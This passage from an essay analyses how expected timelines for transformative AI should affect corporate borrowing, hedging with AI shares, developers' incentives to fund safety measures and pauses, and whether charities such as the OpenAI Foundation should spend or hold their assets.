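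The difference is small for a healthy company. On $1 billion of debt, an extra 0.08 percentage points costs $800,000 a year. A company that plans to pay out most of its cash before the transition could face a larger increase, since its lenders would depend on what it earned afterwards.

### Buying AI shares as insurance

A firm can use AI shares as insurance, as households do in Chen's model. Suppose a family owns a grocery chain worth $100 million, and the transition would cut the chain's value to $40 million and triple the price of AI shares. If the family put $30 million of the chain's profits into AI shares instead of new stores, the shares would gain $60 million and cover the whole loss.

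The shareholders of a listed chain gain little if the chain buys AI shares, because they can buy the shares themselves. Buying them makes more sense for a family with most of its wealth in the business, or for a firm that would need the money to pay its debts or rebuild its stores after the transition.

The insurance could fail just when the family needs it. Companies that don't yet exist might make the profits, or the government might tax the profits away. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how beliefs about timing should affect efforts to make AI go well, shares in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if transformative AI arrives soon. If it arrives later, a slump in AI is more likely to crash the share prices, and competitors are more likely to overtake these companies. A firm that expects the transition only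 after 15 years should therefore spread its insurance over many more companies, including makers of chips and power equipment.

### Paying for safety

Some transitions could destroy the company along with much else. A safety measure that lowers the chance of such a transition by Δ is worth Δ times what the owners would lose in one. Suppose a developer will be worth $1 trillion after a good transition and nothing after a ruinous one. A measure that lowers the risk of ruin by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to its owners at the time of the transition. With a required return of 10 percent, the present value is $7.5 billion if λ is 30 percent and $3.3 billion if λ is 5 percent.

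Short timelines therefore make a given reduction in risk more valuable to the owners, but they also leave less time to achieve it. A research program that needs ten years does not lower the risk if the transition comes in three.

When one developer makes AI safer, its rivals benefit too. With three developers of equal value, a one-point reduction in risk for all of them is worth $7.5 billion to each and $22.5 billion in total. A measure that achieves this for $12 billion would lose money for a developer paying alone but would be worthwhile if the three split the cost at $4 billion each. If the developer spent the money on compute instead, it would keep most of the gain and might take business from its rivals. Everyone outside the three companies also benefits from the safety measure, but that benefit doesn't appear in any developer's profit.

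This argument is weaker for ordinary accidents. A developer that stops its own model from leaking customers' data or breaking into other companies' computers avoids lawsuits and lost sales, and keeps most of that benefit itself. Developers therefore have a much stronger financial reason to prevent failures that customers would notice and blame on them than to pay for research that would prevent a catastrophe any of them could cause.

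The waiting rule might also suggest delaying safety research, since better AI could do it faster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a developer should pause to do this research. In the paper's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent without a pause. Pausing at the stage the paper calls the Automated Coder, when AI takes over programming, lowers the chance to 15 percent, and no later start does better. This holds even if better models make safety research three times as productive, because knowledge gained early protects every later step. Starting later is better only if early findings also go out of date quickly, in which case the best time to start is about nine months in. The 75 percent is an assumption, so the scenario is better evidence about timing than about how much danger a pause would remove.

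### Owners who want something other than profit

A charity that owns part of an AI company has to choose between spending money now and keeping it invested. Suppose a dollar spent today does one unit of good, and a dollar's worth of assets bought today will do *m* units once the transition comes. Until then the assets earn a return of *i* a year. Holding a dollar gains *i* in a year without a transition, but with probability λ it ends up doing only *m* units of good. The charity should therefore hold its money only if

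***i* > λ(1 − *m*)**

At a return of 10 percent and λ of 5 percent, the charity should hold its money even if that money will be useless after the transition. If λ is 30 percent, it should hold only if *m* is above about 0.67. Assets that triple in value at the transition reach that threshold if each later dollar does as much good as 22 cents does now. Short timelines therefore favor spending now if the charity expects its money to do less good later, but holding is always better if *m* is greater than 1.

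Donors who have modeled this choice disagree mostly about *m*. Some count only whether humanity survives, so they place almost no value on money left over after the transition and would spend nearly everything beforehand. Others think leftover money would still do good, though less with each extra dollar, and would spend more slowly. Both groups conclude that shorter timelines are a reason to spend faster.

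The formula assumes that each dollar spent this year does as much good as the one before, which stops being true once a charity runs out of good projects. Forethought therefore questions whether short timelines always make giving more effective. It compares three dates for AI that can do all AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If the date is 2027, good researchers will be scarcer than money, and tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully before then. If it is 2035, donors can train people and start organizations, and may be able to hire AI researchers in large numbers during a slower transition. The community of donors and researchers that Forethought has in mind has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, a pace that would make its resources two to six times as large after eight years.

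Forethought's note recommends that people who can work on preventing an AI takeover right away focus on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range, and that funders focus on the longer end. It also estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027, provided people keep control. At the top of that range, a donor whose money would lower the risk equally in both cases should plan for 2027 only if it is at least one and a half times as likely as 2035. Forethought calls the note rough and does not consider how likely each date is, though those odds could outweigh everything else for a donor nearly certain of short timelines.

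The largest case is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose stake in OpenAI is worth about $220 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation. People who want the foundation to wait say the stake may grow so much that spending a dollar now means giving up a far larger gift later. Some imagine it growing a hundredfold in six years, which would make OpenAI worth $85 trillion, most of a year's world output.

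People who want the foundation to spend soon answer that large gifts now would cost it little in that case. Suppose it gave away $20 billion at the end of each year for six years while the company's value grew tenfold. The gifts would lower the final stake by only about 17 percent, to $1.8 trillion. If the value didn't grow at all, the same gifts would use up 54 percent of the stake, but the foundation would have missed no growth by giving early. They add that by the time the foundation has trillions of dollars after the transition, the decisions it hoped to influence may already have been made.

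This is the better argument if the foundation can find good uses for $20 billion a year. Forethought's reasoning makes that doubtful in the short run. The foundation's money is also in a single company, so if a competitor builds transformative AI first, the stake may be worth much less while the danger is just as great. Selling some shares now would protect the foundation against that, whether or not it spent the proceeds immediately.
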